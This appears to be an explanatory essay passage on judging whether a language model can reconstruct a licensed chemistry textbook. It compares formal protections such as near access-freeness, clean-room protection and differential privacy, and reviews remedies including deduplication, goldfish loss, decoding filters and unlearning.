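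Suppose the company has a licence for the textbook, on the condition that nobody can reconstruct the book from the model. The expert types "Define enthalpy", and the model gives the book's definition word for word on the first try. The same happens with all 400 definitions in the book. Of these, 360 have 23 words each and 40 have 43 words each, for a total of 10,000 words, or 4.2% of the book. The expert never gets more than a dozen consecutive words from the rest of the book.

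Whether the company has broken the condition depends on the rule:

| Rule for reconstruction | What the expert finds | Reconstructable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any exact passage of at least 50 tokens | The 40 long definitions qualify | Yes |
| Adversarial compression ratio above 1 | About 6 for a short definition and a five-token prompt | Yes, for each definition |
| At least 5% of the book | 4.2% | No |
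| At least 200 consecutive words | 43 words at most | No |
| Most of the definitions, treated as a separate work | 100% | Yes |
| Anything a customer can see, with a filter that blocks the definitions | Nothing | No |

The company might also argue that the definitions are not the publisher's own. Chemists define many terms in standard wording, and the expert can check this by asking the model for definitions from textbooks published after its training. Suppose this shows that 250 of the short definitions are standard. The remaining 150 contain 4,250 words, or 1.8% of the book. Some of those may also lack copyright protection, if there are only a few sensible ways to define the term.

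The 50-token rule is a good way to show that the weights retain some of the book's wording, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether the company has repackaged the book, because nobody could learn chemistry from 400 definitions. The 5% rule works better for the book as a whole. But if the publisher also sells the definitions as flashcards, the model can replace that product completely. A publisher that cares about the flashcards should name them in the licence as a separate work.

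The 5% rule could also put the company in breach even though the model was no better a substitute for the chapters. This would happen if the book had 480 definitions of the same average length, because the total would be exactly 5%.

### Near access-freeness

Testing a finished model is slow, and a better prompt can always overturn a favourable result. So some computer scientists have looked for properties that a developer could guarantee in advance.

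Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness. It compares the real model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question. For any prompt, the real model may be at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe one to produce a given output, so that

P(real model copies) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(safe model copies)

A smaller k is a stricter limit. If the safe model has a one in 10³⁰ chance of writing a page of chapter four by coincidence, and k is 10, the real model's chance is at most about one in 10²⁷.

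To build such a model, a developer can divide the training data in half and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to one. If the textbook is in only one half, the model trained on the other half has almost no chance of producing chapter four, so the combined model usually has almost none either.

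The definition's main fault is that a model can meet it and still copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves this in two ways. First, the limit applies to each prompt separately, so a model may reveal up to k bits of the training data in every answer. At ten bits per answer, a model built to exploit this could reveal the whole chemistry textbook in roughly 90,000 answers. Second, the two-halves method does not guarantee a small k for every prompt. Cohen describes a model built with this method that reproduces a Dr Seuss book when a prompt describes the book's ideas without quoting it.

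Cohen designed these models to break the definition, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary models would fail. Cohen also reports a legal objection that someone who copied a plaintiff's book cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

### Clean-room protection

Cohen's alternative is based on how engineers copy the function of a rival's product without infringing its copyright. They work in a "clean room", with a description of what the product does but no access to the product itself. If the result resembles the original, they can show that they created it independently.

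Suppose a teacher uses the chemistry model to write a worksheet. For a language model, the clean room is an imaginary setting in which the same teacher uses a model trained without the textbook or anything derived from it. Cohen calls users blameless if their chance of producing a copy there is at most some small number, β. A training method gives clean-room protection if every blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most another small number, κ.

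The definition doesn't protect someone who types out a page and asks the model to repeat it, because that person would get a copy in the clean room too. But it protects more people than the word "blameless" suggests, including a customer who asks for chapter four by name. That customer clearly wants a copy but would not get one in the clean room, so the real model must not supply one either.

The definition's main fault is that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. It also assumes that people who have read a book can avoid repeating it when they write with a model's help. Cohen believes careful people can do this but, when asking why, admits, "I don't have a good answer."

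### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is an older idea that limits how much any one item in the training data can affect the result. For any possible outcome,

P(outcome with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

where ε and δ are numbers the developer chooses, and smaller values give more protection. To achieve this, developers typically limit how much each item can change the weights and add random noise during training.

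Cohen proves that differential privacy provides clean-room protection if the dataset contains no more than one item derived from any copyrighted work. Leaving out some small terms, a user's risk of copying with the real model is at most e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of copyrighted works involved and β is the user's chance of copying in the clean room. With 20,000 works and an ε of 5, a β of one in a billion limits the risk to about 0.3%. If β is one in a million, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no protection.

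The main problem is that a work is rarely a single item in the dataset. If thousands of websites quote chapter four, each page counts as a separate item, and together the pages can have a large effect on the weights. Cohen thinks a developer could remove all such overlaps from a dataset of tens of thousands of items, but calls this "hopeless" for the datasets needed to train large models.

The noise also makes models less useful. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its developers detected no memorisation in their tests but acknowledge that it was less capable than models trained without such protection.

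### What a developer can do

Removing duplicates before training and changing the training method both affect what ends up in the weights, while a filter affects only what users see. Trying to remove a work after training changes the weights, but it may hide the text without erasing it.

Removing duplicates is the simplest of these remedies. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier research in which removing exact repetitions from training data reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold. But lightly edited copies contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact ones. A developer therefore has to look for copies of chapter four with a changed heading or a few missing words, which is harder than searching for identical text.

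A method called goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the prediction task. It works best if the developer leaves out the same tokens each time a passage appears, since otherwise the model could learn them from another copy. *Apertus* (2025), a paper about an open-weight model trained this way, compares goldfish loss with ordinary training for models with one, three and eight billion weights. Goldfish loss kept verbatim recall low at all three sizes. A model might still learn most of the words between the gaps, so a developer should also test for near-verbatim text.

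Later training can undo this work. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes further training of Llama 3.2 on public-domain English and Dutch works. The models reproduced almost none of the text before this training, but afterwards nearly all their answers were exact or near-exact copies of passages from those works. A company that trains its finished chemistry model further on one textbook may therefore get a model that reproduces the textbook.

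Filters range from simple programs that block long matches to methods that change how the software picks tokens. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) runs a model trained on mixed data alongside a safer one trained only on permissively licensed text. It limits how far the first model's choices can depart from the second's, both at each step and over the whole answer. Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two. Like any filter, it works only if the company runs the model itself.

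Removing a work from a finished model is called unlearning. The developer first has to identify the text to remove, which is hard because pieces of a popular song or book are scattered across the training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) tests different ways of choosing this text. Whenever a method strongly suppressed the target, it also suppressed a substantial amount of other material.

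Schwarzschild and colleagues found that several unlearning methods hardly reduced memorisation by their measure, because short prompts still produced the supposedly forgotten text. *GROM* (2026) reports a better result with a new method, tested on the *Harry Potter* novels. Rounding a model's weights to fewer digits can bring back hidden text, but it did not do so after GROM, and the result was the same for a model retrained without the novels. This is encouraging, but rounding is only one way to recover text. A publisher should also ask for a test with further training, which has brought back long passages that chatbots had stopped reciting.

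The most reliable remedy is to train a new model without the textbook. This is expensive for a large model, and the developer still has to find the pages that other people have copied onto the web.
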